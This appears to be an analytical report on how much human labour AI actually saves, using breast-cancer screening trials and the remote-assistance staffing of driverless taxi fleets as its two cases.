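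Nearly all of this work confirms that nothing is wrong. In Norway in 2024, screening found cancer in 0.63% of the women who attended (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*). Radiologists are also scarce. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) cites a 30% shortfall in the UK and a forecast of 40% by 2028. A hospital that cuts a reading will therefore probably move radiologists to other patients rather than dismiss them, so the gross saving comes as working time rather than a smaller wage bill.

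AI can replace part of double reading in two ways. It can sort scans by risk, so that most go to one radiologist and only the riskiest go to two. Or it can act as an independent second reader of every scan, with arbitration whenever its verdict differs from the radiologist's.

### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from MASAI, a randomised trial within Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, commercial software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

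*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates and the reduction in readings come from an earlier analysis, which the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
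|---|---|---|
| Screen readings | 44% fewer | – |
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. If only one radiologist had read each scan, the number of readings would have fallen by 50%. It fell by 44%, so about one scan in eight still had two readings.

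Screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers, with far less reading by radiologists and no loss of specificity. The trial is the strongest evidence so far that an organisation can cut a human check without loss, because it was large and randomised, and the researchers waited two years to count the cancers that screening had missed.

The trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. With about 53,000 women in each group, there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. An 18% increase would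 mean about 32 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the trial makes a larger increase than that unlikely.

Sensitivity rose mostly because AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. Interval cancers, the ones screening missed, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers would have been found at the next screening round, so finding them early may have spared women harsher treatment, but others might never have caused harm. According to the European position paper, a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers, 38 against 48, though these numbers are small.

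MASAI removed one reader from most scans and gave the remaining reader software to help find cancers. Its results therefore support using one radiologist with AI over two without it, but not removing a reader without adding AI. They also come from one version of one product, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, on old Norwegian mammograms, the newer of two versions of a commercial model gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Under MASAI's rule, an update like that changes which women get a second reader, so a hospital would need to test it before switching.

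The trial's 44% is also based only on the number of readings. It excludes what the hospitals paid for the software and for treating the additional cancers, so it is not a net saving.

### Counting arbitration

An AI second reader replaces a person on every scan it can process, but it creates work because it disagrees with radiologists more often than they disagree with each other. One likely reason is that human second readers are not always independent. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, and at four of them the second reader could see the first reader's decision.

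The team, from Google and several British hospitals and universities, ran Google's software on mammograms from 125,000 women, most of whom had attended screening in 2015 or 2016. They replaced the second reader's recorded decision with the software's and worked out how many cases would then have needed arbitration. They counted each arbitration as five single readings, because in an older British study an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single reading took 25.

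Warren and colleagues tested the same software at two London centres but used real arbitrators. Twenty-two radiologists and specialist radiographers, working in pairs, decided 8,732 cases without knowing how each had turned out. Centre 1 arbitrated only cases on which the two readers disagreed, while centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

Converting both studies to 100,000 women, with an arbitration worth five readings, gives these totals:

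| Per 100,000 women | Five NHS services | London centre 1 | London centre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening readings by people, before AI | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Screening readings by people, with AI | 107,200 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Arbitrations before AI | 6,200 | 3,900 | 11,300 |
| Arbitrations with AI | 9,900 | 9,400 | 13,800 |
| Total before AI, in single readings | 231,000 | 219,400 | 256,600 |
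| Total with AI, in single readings | 156,800 | 146,900 | 169,200 |
| Saving in reading time | 32% | 33% | 34% |

The five services still need more than 100,000 readings because two people had to read the roughly 7% of scans that the software could not process, including those of women with breast implants. The London columns exclude such women. Including them lowers the combined London saving to about 31%, so the two studies agree closely.

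Warren and colleagues themselves report savings of 36% and 44% for the two centres. Their counts produce those percentages only if the starting total excludes the arbitrations that already took place under double reading. Excluding them changes the saving by ten percentage points at centre 2, which was arbitrating more than a tenth of its cases before AI was introduced.

Across the five services, dropping the second reader saves 92,800 readings per 100,000 women, but the extra arbitration takes the equivalent of 18,700 readings, about a fifth of the saving. The true figure depends on how long each arbitration takes. Hovda and colleagues allow five minutes for each of two or three radiologists, compared with one minute for an ordinary reading, and chose these generous times to avoid underestimating the work. On that basis, an arbitration takes as much radiologist time as 12.5 readings, and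 the saving falls from 32% to 17%.

Evidence from Scotland suggests that the extra cases may take much less time. In the GEMINI study, NHS staff used AI as an additional reader that could send a case back for review after the normal process had cleared it. It flagged 1,345 cases, or 12.4%. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that about 90% of these took no longer than a routine reading. Senior readers dismissed more than half of them after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the software had not considered. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. If every extra arbitration in the five NHS services took only as long as one reading, the saving would be about 39%.

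The London study also suggests that an AI second reader would find fewer additional cancers than Kelly and colleagues calculated. They put the increase in detection from pairing a radiologist with AI at 18% to 20%, but they couldn't know how an arbitration panel would have judged the additional cases. In London, real panels rejected most such cases. Detection after arbitration was 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 7.6 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

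Before arbitration, either the first radiologist or the software had flagged 32% of the women who later developed interval cancers. After arbitration, the panels would have recalled only 9% of them, compared with 6% under ordinary double reading. The panels overruled 93 of the software's correct flags. For 36 of the 84 women whose cancers experts had located on the scan, the software had marked the wrong place, so the panel had no good reason to accept its flag. For another 24, it had marked only the cancer. The panels' task was hard because more than nine in ten of their cases involved no cancer. They correctly overruled the software in 2,307 cases where it had flagged a healthy woman.

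An AI second reader in London therefore saved about a third of reading time and left the detection rate about the same. That is a good result for a programme short of staff, but one that hopes to detect more cancers, as Sweden did, would need arbitrators who can tell when the software is right. In a survey after the study, 12 of 21 readers said the software was unreliable when earlier mammograms existed, since it does not analyse them, and 12 said it flagged too many calcifications, small mineral deposits that are usually harmless.

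Danish studies have tested both designs. RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* reports a simulation on more than 249,000 mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark, in which using AI as the second reader reduced workload by 48.7% and sensitivity by 1.5%. The Capital Region sorted scans by risk in practice and sent about 70% of them to a single reader. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports that reading fell by 33.5%, detection rose from 0.70% to 0.82% of women, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed, but the results are in the same direction as MASAI's.

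### How long the remaining scans take

A radiologist who no longer reads the easy scans spends longer on each of the others. The clearest measurements come from the German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Some of its authors work for Vara, which makes the AI software used in the study. Two radiologists still read every scan, but they could choose a viewer that tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, the viewer raised an alert, called a safety net.

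The median reading time was 16 seconds for scans tagged as normal, 30 seconds for untagged scans and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The mean was 39 seconds for the normal scans and 67 seconds for all the others. The software tagged 59% of the scans in the AI group as normal. If radiologists had stopped reading those, they would still have had 41% of the scans to read, but these took about 54% of the reading time, so the average time per scan would have risen by a third. Canale's formula describes this effect, which is milder here than in the worked example, where a fifth of the cases took half of the time.

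Even 54% may be too low. Radiologists knew which scans the software had tagged and may have read those scans faster because of the tag. The researchers could not time readings in the control group, so nobody knows how long the same scans would have taken without it.

Eisemann and colleagues also estimated that if no one had read the scans the software tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among those 154,891 scans, or one in about 7,700. Finding each cancer took roughly 170 hours of reading, at 39 seconds per scan for each of two readers, as well as about 400 consensus conferences (the German form of arbitration) and 95 recalls. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first passed the scan.

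A programme could reasonably conclude that those hours would save more lives elsewhere. However, PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and they used it more often for scans that turned out to have a normal tag. The researchers adjusted for this, and their results held up under several alternative methods, but the estimate for unread scans is still only a calculation, because no one has run a system that leaves scans unread.

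### Recalls, upkeep and total cost

Reading screening mammograms is a small part of a breast radiologist's job. Hovda and colleagues collected staffing figures from all 16 Norwegian breast centres, which had 70.7 full-time radiologist positions in 2024. Reading 247,000 mammograms twice took 6.5 of those positions, or 9% of the total. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 3.3 positions, under 5% of the radiologists' time.

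A rise in recalls could cancel the saving on reading, because each recalled woman needs about an hour of a radiologist's time. Norway recalls 3.2% of the women it screens, which takes 6.2 radiologist positions. If AI raised the rate to 5.5%, recalls would take 10.8 positions, an increase larger than the saving. The saving would disappear at a recall rate of about 4.9%. These figures don't include the scans, biopsies and nurses' time that recalled women also need, or the days of worry for many who turn out not to have cancer.

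Recall rates have changed little in practice. The German rate was 37.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 38.3 without. In London, the rate after arbitration was 3.9% with AI and 4.2% without. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that an interim analysis of MASAI found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the same false-positive rate in both groups. Recalls stayed low in London because people reviewed the software's flags before recalling anyone, so a hospital that cut arbitration to save money would probably recall more women.

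The software also needs tuning. When Kelly and colleagues connected it to live screening at 12 London sites in late 2023, without letting it influence any decision, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the threshold for flagging using scans from about 2016, and since then the services had bought newer X-ray machines and their radiologists had become more selective. After about two weeks, the researchers adjusted the threshold, which lowered the software's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

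In a live service, each unnecessary flag would have gone to arbitration. If the software flagged 12% of women instead of the 6.5% it flagged in the older scans, it could add around 5,500 arbitrations per 100,000 women and reduce the saving from 32% to about 20%. Two weeks of that would be tolerable, but a slower drift would be more dangerous because it could go unnoticed. Kelly and colleagues found that rates varied so much from week to week that drift was hard to detect.

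None of the three teams did a full cost-effectiveness analysis. Warren and colleagues suggest that one could help plan trials and the introduction of AI into NHS screening. Kelly and colleagues say their study design could not capture the cost of assessment clinics and further tests. Hovda and colleagues list what such an analysis would have to include, such as licence fees, hardware, IT work, local testing and continuing quality checks. Some of this work needs the same radiologists and medical physicists whom AI is supposed to relieve.

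By a rough calculation, the reading time saved would pay for the software only if the software and its upkeep cost less than about £1.50 per woman. The saving across the five NHS services comes to about 74,000 readings per 100,000 women. At a minute each, that is around 1,240 hours, or almost exactly one radiologist's working year as Hovda and colleagues define it. The calculation assumes that a radiologist costs £150,000 a year to employ, a figure chosen only for illustration. At 25 seconds per reading, the time recorded in the British study, the limit would be about 60 pence. Above the limit, a programme would have to justify the purchase by the cancers the software detects or by the shortage of staff. Hovda and colleagues similarly suggest that the main benefit of AI may be better detection.

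The UK plans to gather more evidence through a large trial called EDITH. As organisers prepared to recruit patients, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that AI would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

### The independence of a second opinion

A second reader is useful because they can catch cancers the first one misses. Suppose two radiologists each miss 20 of every 100 cancers visible on the scans. If their mistakes are unrelated, only about four will be missed by both. If one follows the other, together they will still miss 20, at twice the cost. Real pairs fall in between, because a faint cancer is hard for anyone to see.

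Software can also supply an independent opinion, and it may differ more from the first radiologist's than a second radiologist's would. In the simulation by Kelly and colleagues, a radiologist paired with AI picked up 231 cancers that two radiologists had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. But the pair provides two independent opinions only if the radiologist forms a view without relying on the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little scrutiny, can undermine that independence. Radiologists also have a legal reason to accept the software's suggestions, since jurors may be harsher on a doctor who overruled a correct AI warning.

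The risk of automation bias depends on how the AI is used. When AI is the second reader, the first radiologist works without it, so the bias can arise only at arbitration. In MASAI, most scans were read by a single radiologist with the software's help. If that radiologist trusted a low score too much, no one else would check the scan. MASAI's higher sensitivity shows that any such bias caused radiologists to miss fewer cancers than the software helped them find, at least over the 20 months in which the trial enrolled women.

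One experiment suggests that AI support can make radiologists less thorough. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of mammograms containing far more cancers than usual, with and without AI support. With AI support, the mean time to double-read an examination fell by 38%, from 21 seconds to 13. Radiologists raised fewer false alarms (specificity rose by 28%) but missed more cancers (sensitivity fell by 7%). They would produce this pattern if they moved on when the software flagged nothing.

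Other explanations are possible. Without AI, the radiologists in the experiment recalled women far more readily than those who originally screened the same women, perhaps because they expected to see many cancers and no patient would suffer from a false alarm. Using AI may have brought their recall rate closer to its usual level. The radiologists in the experiment also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI changes how radiologists decide than that it would cause them to miss 7% more cancers in a clinic.

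The London arbitrators erred in the other direction. Fifteen of the 21 who answered the survey said they only "somewhat trusted" the software, and their panels rejected 93 correct flags. Only one of the 22 had used AI for this work before, so their trust might grow with experience. More trust would help the panels catch some of the cancers they missed, but it would also make them more likely to accept false alarms.

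Hospitals can protect a radiologist's independence by withholding the software's assessment until the radiologist has read the scan. PRAIM's safety net alerted radiologists only after they had judged a scan normal, whereas its "normal" tags appeared in the worklist before anyone had opened the scan. Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and accepted 1,077, slightly under half, so they evidently weren't accepting them by reflex. Hospitals can also tell radiologists how reliable the software's reading of a particular scan is likely to be. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system of this type that researchers presented at a radiology conference in December 2026.

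### Unaided skill after AI arrives

Using software could also weaken the skills radiologists need when it is wrong or unavailable, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators. The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the doctor used the AI.

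The researchers compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers suggest that doctors who had got used to AI became less attentive without it.

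The study was observational, and its critics have several good objections. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two periods, so the later ones may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. The centres also became much busier, performing 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and doctors find fewer growths when they are hurried.

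The results with AI raise a further doubt, because doctors who used it in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it three months earlier. Randomised trials have generally shown that AI increases detection, so something else had probably changed, such as the patients or the workload. A loss of skill could still explain part of the fall. Three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise polyps, but it may be long enough to start relying on the software to point them out.

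Radiologists in a mammography programme like Sweden's still read scans every day, but they have fewer readings to share. The 22 readers in the London study averaged about 6,000 examinations a year. If the number of readings fell by 44% and all 22 stayed, each would read about 3,400. The programme could instead keep each reader at 6,000 and need only 12 readers. That would preserve their practice but leave fewer people to cover the work if the software had to be switched off.

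## How many people it takes to run a driverless taxi fleet

In the screening programmes above, at least one radiologist still read every scan. A driverless taxi company removes the driver and keeps a smaller staff elsewhere to handle what the software can't. A driver's pay is one of the largest costs of running a taxi, so the gross saving is big. The net saving depends on how many people the company has to employ outside the car, and companies disclose little about that.

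The fullest public account comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he sent seven driverless vehicle companies 14 questions about the people who help the vehicles remotely. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven companies refused to disclose how often these people step in, but most described how the help works, who gives it and how the companies manage fatigue among them.

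### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance is advice that a person gives from a distance to a driverless vehicle, which still drives itself. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compares it to the help a dispatcher gives a truck driver. Aurora's staff cannot steer or brake the company's driverless trucks.

Ryan McNamara, head of operations at the robotaxi company Waymo, described the company's process in his reply to Markey. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way round it, it sends a question to a pool of agents. The system assigns the question to a free agent certified for that type of question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a passenger has left the car dirty. The agent usually answers within seconds, while the car's software stays in control of the driving. The software then checks the advice against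 current sensor data and follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car postponed a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent meanwhile returns to the pool and takes a question from another car.

Waymo's cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and McNamara says the cars resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies. He therefore argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the cars drive. That is fair, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, and Waymo withheld that figure too.

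Remote driving is a different job because the driver steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless link, and has to concentrate on one car for as long as it is moving. Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may do this. As a last resort, they can take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, which avoids waiting for somebody to come and move it. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

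A remotely driven fleet would need about one person for every moving car. With remote assistance, the number depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to handle. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 36 seconds, ten agents are busy on average. The company needs more than ten on duty because requests arrive unevenly and sometimes many at once, as they did during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025.

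### Cars per person

The first widely discussed staffing figures came from Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise halted operations in late 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, as ETSC's *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles* recounts. The New York Times then reported that Cruise had employed 1.5 workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, replied that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company told CNBC that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars.

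The two staffing figures are compatible because the 1.5 covers the whole operations staff across all shifts, while the second figure covers only the remote assistants on duty at one time. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. On that basis, Cruise needed between 0.21 and 0.28 remote assistants on its payroll per car, less than a fifth of the 1.5 operations workers it had per car.

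Cruise's figures also allow a rough estimate of utilisation, the share of a shift that a worker spends actively handling cases. An assistant with 15 cars that each need help 2% of the time is busy for 30% of a shift, while one with 20 cars that each need help 4% of the time is busy for 80%.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The 70 include its Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other emergencies. To keep 70 posts filled around the clock, Waymo would need at least 294 people, or about one for every ten vehicles. Covering holidays, illness and training would require more.

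Only some of the 3,000 vehicles are driving at any given time. Together they cover just over four million miles a week. If they average 15 mph, a speed assumed here for illustration, about 1,600 would be on the road at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent on duty. All of these ratios come from dividing Waymo's published totals. The company told Markey that its official ratio was confidential because competitors could learn from it how Waymo plans to grow.

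Waymo's cars may need help often, even though only 70 people provide it. If each request took 30 seconds and the agents never paused, they could handle 8,400 an hour, or one for every three miles the fleet drives. The true rate must be lower, since nobody works without a pause, but the size of the staff alone doesn't show how much lower.

The fleet has also changed since February, when Waymo was serving six cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas in September. The February ratio may therefore no longer hold, and Herger notes that Waymo does not disclose exact fleet sizes.

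Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported in 2025 that one remote assistant could monitor up to 20 vehicles. Its chief executive, James Peng, said in the *Second Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that he was confident of reaching 30 vehicles per assistant by the end of that year. A year later, its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said in the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the ratio had "improved significantly", but gave no number.

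China's national guidelines call for far more people. The Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let a city approve fully autonomous taxis with no safety officer on board if there is at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Less capable taxis must carry a safety officer. Translators at Georgetown University had found no final version of these trial guidelines by October 2025.

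Pony.ai's 20 cars per person and the ministry's three may refer to different jobs. A safety officer must be able to take control of the car in an emergency, whereas a remote assistant, as the term is used in the United States, only advises. The ministry's stricter requirement also has defenders, such as Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, who said driverless cars should have a professional backup driver until companies prove them safer than human drivers.

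| | Vehicles per person on duty | Vehicles per person employed, with round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxi | 1 | 0.24 |
| Chinese trial guideline, 2023 | 3 at most | 0.7 |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15–20 | 3.6–4.8 |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | up to 20 | 4.8 |
| Pony.ai, target for end of 2025 | 30 | 7.1 |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | 10 |

Waymo is at the bottom of the table partly because the two companies' figures measure different things. Waymo's figure of 43 cars per agent includes every car it owns, even those that are charging, while Pony.ai's figure of 20 is the number of cars one person can monitor. Counting only moving cars, Waymo has 23 per agent, which is close to Pony.ai's 2025 figure.

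Some of Waymo's saving also comes from location, since about half of its remote agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office found that no other company in the inquiry used staff abroad. Like TikTok's saving from using contractors in Colombia, this part of Waymo's saving does not come from better software.

### Everyone else a fleet needs

Besides driving, a taxi driver notices when a passenger has fallen ill, wipes down the back seat, fills the tank and waits for the police after a crash. A driverless fleet has to pay others to do these other tasks. McNamara describes the remote agents as a small part of Waymo's workforce, and lists mechanics, electricians, security guards, depot managers, people who prepare cars for the next passenger, and professional drivers who test the technology.

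Waymo's Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States, handles crashes. They talk to the police and the passenger, gather data for regulators and arrange towing. After a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The student reported minor injuries. One such call can take an agent far longer than dozens of ordinary questions, so a fleet needs spare staff for rare events.

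Cleaning is a steady expense. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a Waymo depot worker who had found worse things than human faeces on back seats. Without a driver to refuse a drunk passenger or stop someone from lighting a cigarette, the car can only report the mess afterwards.

When advice can't get a car moving, someone has to retrieve it. Motional, another company that answered Markey, sends its own field staff. But Fortune (2026) reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, complained at a hearing in March that police and other responders were having to move stuck robotaxis and were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Taxpayers pay for this work, so it doesn't reduce the savings in the company's accounts.

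A large breakdown can prevent a company from expanding, on top of the expense of recovering its cars. Around 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the streets of Wuhan in March 2026, some with passengers stranded in fast traffic. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that the authorities then suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding vehicles. These restrictions delayed Baidu's competitors too.

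Pony.ai claims to need very few people on the ground. Lou said three per 100 robotaxis were enough for daily operations, because the cars find a charger and park by themselves. He was answering a question that also covered remote assistance, but his figure can hardly include it, because at one assistant for every 30 cars, 100 cars need more than three assistants on duty.

### Shifts and breaks

An agent who answers questions for hours gets tired, and the replies to Markey show how differently companies limit this.

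| | Typical shift | Breaks | If an agent is too tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the desk | Can report it without penalty and take time off |
| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch | Managers take the agent off duty |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch | Need not continue |
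| Waymo | 9 hours | Agents can log out when they need to | Encouraged to log out |

Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, alternating between three and four a week, which averages 42 hours. Four people can therefore staff one desk around the clock, not counting cover for breaks and holidays. Twelve hours is a long time to stay ready to help a truck, though Aurora trains its staff to recognise fatigue and promises not to punish anyone who reports it.

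May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and ride services, has the most exact rule on breaks. Its main shift runs from 9:45 a.m. to 6:00 p.m., with a 30-minute lunch and five short breaks totaling 50 minutes, which leaves 6 hours 55 minutes of active work. If lunch is unpaid, the short breaks take up 10.8% of the 7 hours 45 minutes of paid time. If lunch is paid, lunch and the short breaks together take up 16.2%. By the same method, Tesla's two short breaks take up 6.3% of paid time, not counting lunch.

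Generous breaks add little to the cost of running a large fleet, so cost is a weak reason for a company to skimp on rest. With May Mobility's short breaks, staffing a post around the clock would take 4.7 people instead of 4.2. Waymo would need about 330 agents for its 70 posts, some 35 more than without breaks, and would still have nine vehicles for each agent. The wages of those 35 would be spread over 3,000 cars.

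Waymo relies more on its agents' judgement. They can log out whenever they feel tired, and the system immediately sends their work to others. This suits people whose fatigue varies from day to day. But Waymo measures agents by handling time as well as correctness, so someone who worries about their numbers may put off a break that a fixed rule would require.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote assistance agents are and can also reduce their workload by offering fewer robotaxis when they are too busy. A small staff can then cost the company fares, a loss that a budget for remote assistance would not include.

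### The school bus in Austin

On January 12, 2026, just before eight in the morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

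The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car that drove past a school bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, after a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No" to a query. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The findings are preliminary, and the board had not yet determined the probable cause.

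The car had made the right decision before it requested help, and the human check made things worse, as it did with the simulated reviewer in the first section. The case also shows a weakness in the companies' main assurance, that their software will reject unsafe advice. The software can reject a suggested path if the car's sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is harder for it to reject a wrong answer about whether a bus's signals are on, because it requested help when it was unsure.

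The agent was in Michigan, so moving Waymo's overseas jobs to the United States would not have prevented the mistake. Markey's office suggested that the agent might have lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images over a slow connection. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold Philippine licences, and their median delay is 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for agents in the United States. That difference of a tenth of a second would not easily explain the mistake, since the car had stopped and other traffic passed before the answer came. The NTSB's published findings do not establish whether the agent was hurried, misread the image or chose the wrong button.

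Waymo could reduce the risk by keeping the car stopped unless two agents agree that it may go. That would double the work for one rare type of question and delay some journeys behind parked buses, but these drawbacks are minor compared with hitting a child.

Human error accounts for only part of Waymo's school bus violations in Austin, and perhaps a small part. The city's school district has reported at least 19 violations, according to School Bus Fleet. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software, but more violations followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one in late March. The NTSB has linked remote advice to the January 12 case, but it has not said that remote agents caused the others. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

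At the end of March, Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance across the industry. In his letter, he accepts that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard, but he objects that each company sets its own standards for them and hides how often it uses them.

### What is left of the driver's wage

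Waymo's published totals allow a rough estimate of the cost of remote assistance. With 70 on duty at all times, agents work a total of 11,760 hours a week. The fleet provides about 400,000 rides in that time, or 34 per agent-hour. The table compares four staffing levels for the same 3,000 cars and 400,000 weekly rides, assuming that every worker costs $30 an hour and that the cars average 15 mph, as before.

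| Staffing | Cost per ride |
|---|---|
| A driver in every moving car | $20.00 |
| Cruise's 1.5 workers per vehicle, all operations staff | $13.50 |
| One remote safety officer for every three moving cars | $6.67 |
| Waymo's 70 remote agents | $0.88 |

Remote assistance at Waymo's level costs about 4% of what the company saves on drivers. Tripling the number of agents would raise that to only 13%. Staffing at the level in the Chinese guideline would cost a third of the saving, and the staff that Cruise reportedly had in 2023 would cost two-thirds. Not all of Cruise's 1.5 workers per vehicle were an extra cost of going driverless, because a traditional taxi company also pays mechanics and dispatchers. Even so, depots, cleaning and retrieval probably affect the net saving far more than remote agents do.

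The need for remote help also appears to be falling. McNamara says that better software has "materially reduced" Waymo's requests per mile and that staffing will follow, though he gives no figures. Motional reports that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. This suggests that the cars handle such obstacles better, but a share of interactions doesn't show how many requests remain. Expansion may increase the need for help. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they were not prepared for as they enter more cities.

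The best financial evidence comes from China. Gasgoo's *Has the Robotaxi Math Finally Been Solved?* (2026) reports that Pony.ai began making a profit on each vehicle in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. On its best day in Shenzhen, in March, the average car completed 25 trips and brought in 394 yuan (about $57), at least as much as a local ride-hailing driver earns in a day. WeRide, a competitor, broke even on each vehicle in Abu Dhabi after it removed the safety drivers. This is close to a direct test of how much removing them saves, since the company had been paying for both the software and a person to watch it.

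The cost of equipment is unlikely to cancel the gain, since Pony.ai's 2027 car will be cheap for a taxi of any kind. According to *Pony.ai Reports Record Quarterly Robotaxi Revenue, Raises Revenue Outlook and Fleet Target* (2026), its parts, including the base vehicle and batteries, will cost less than $33,000.

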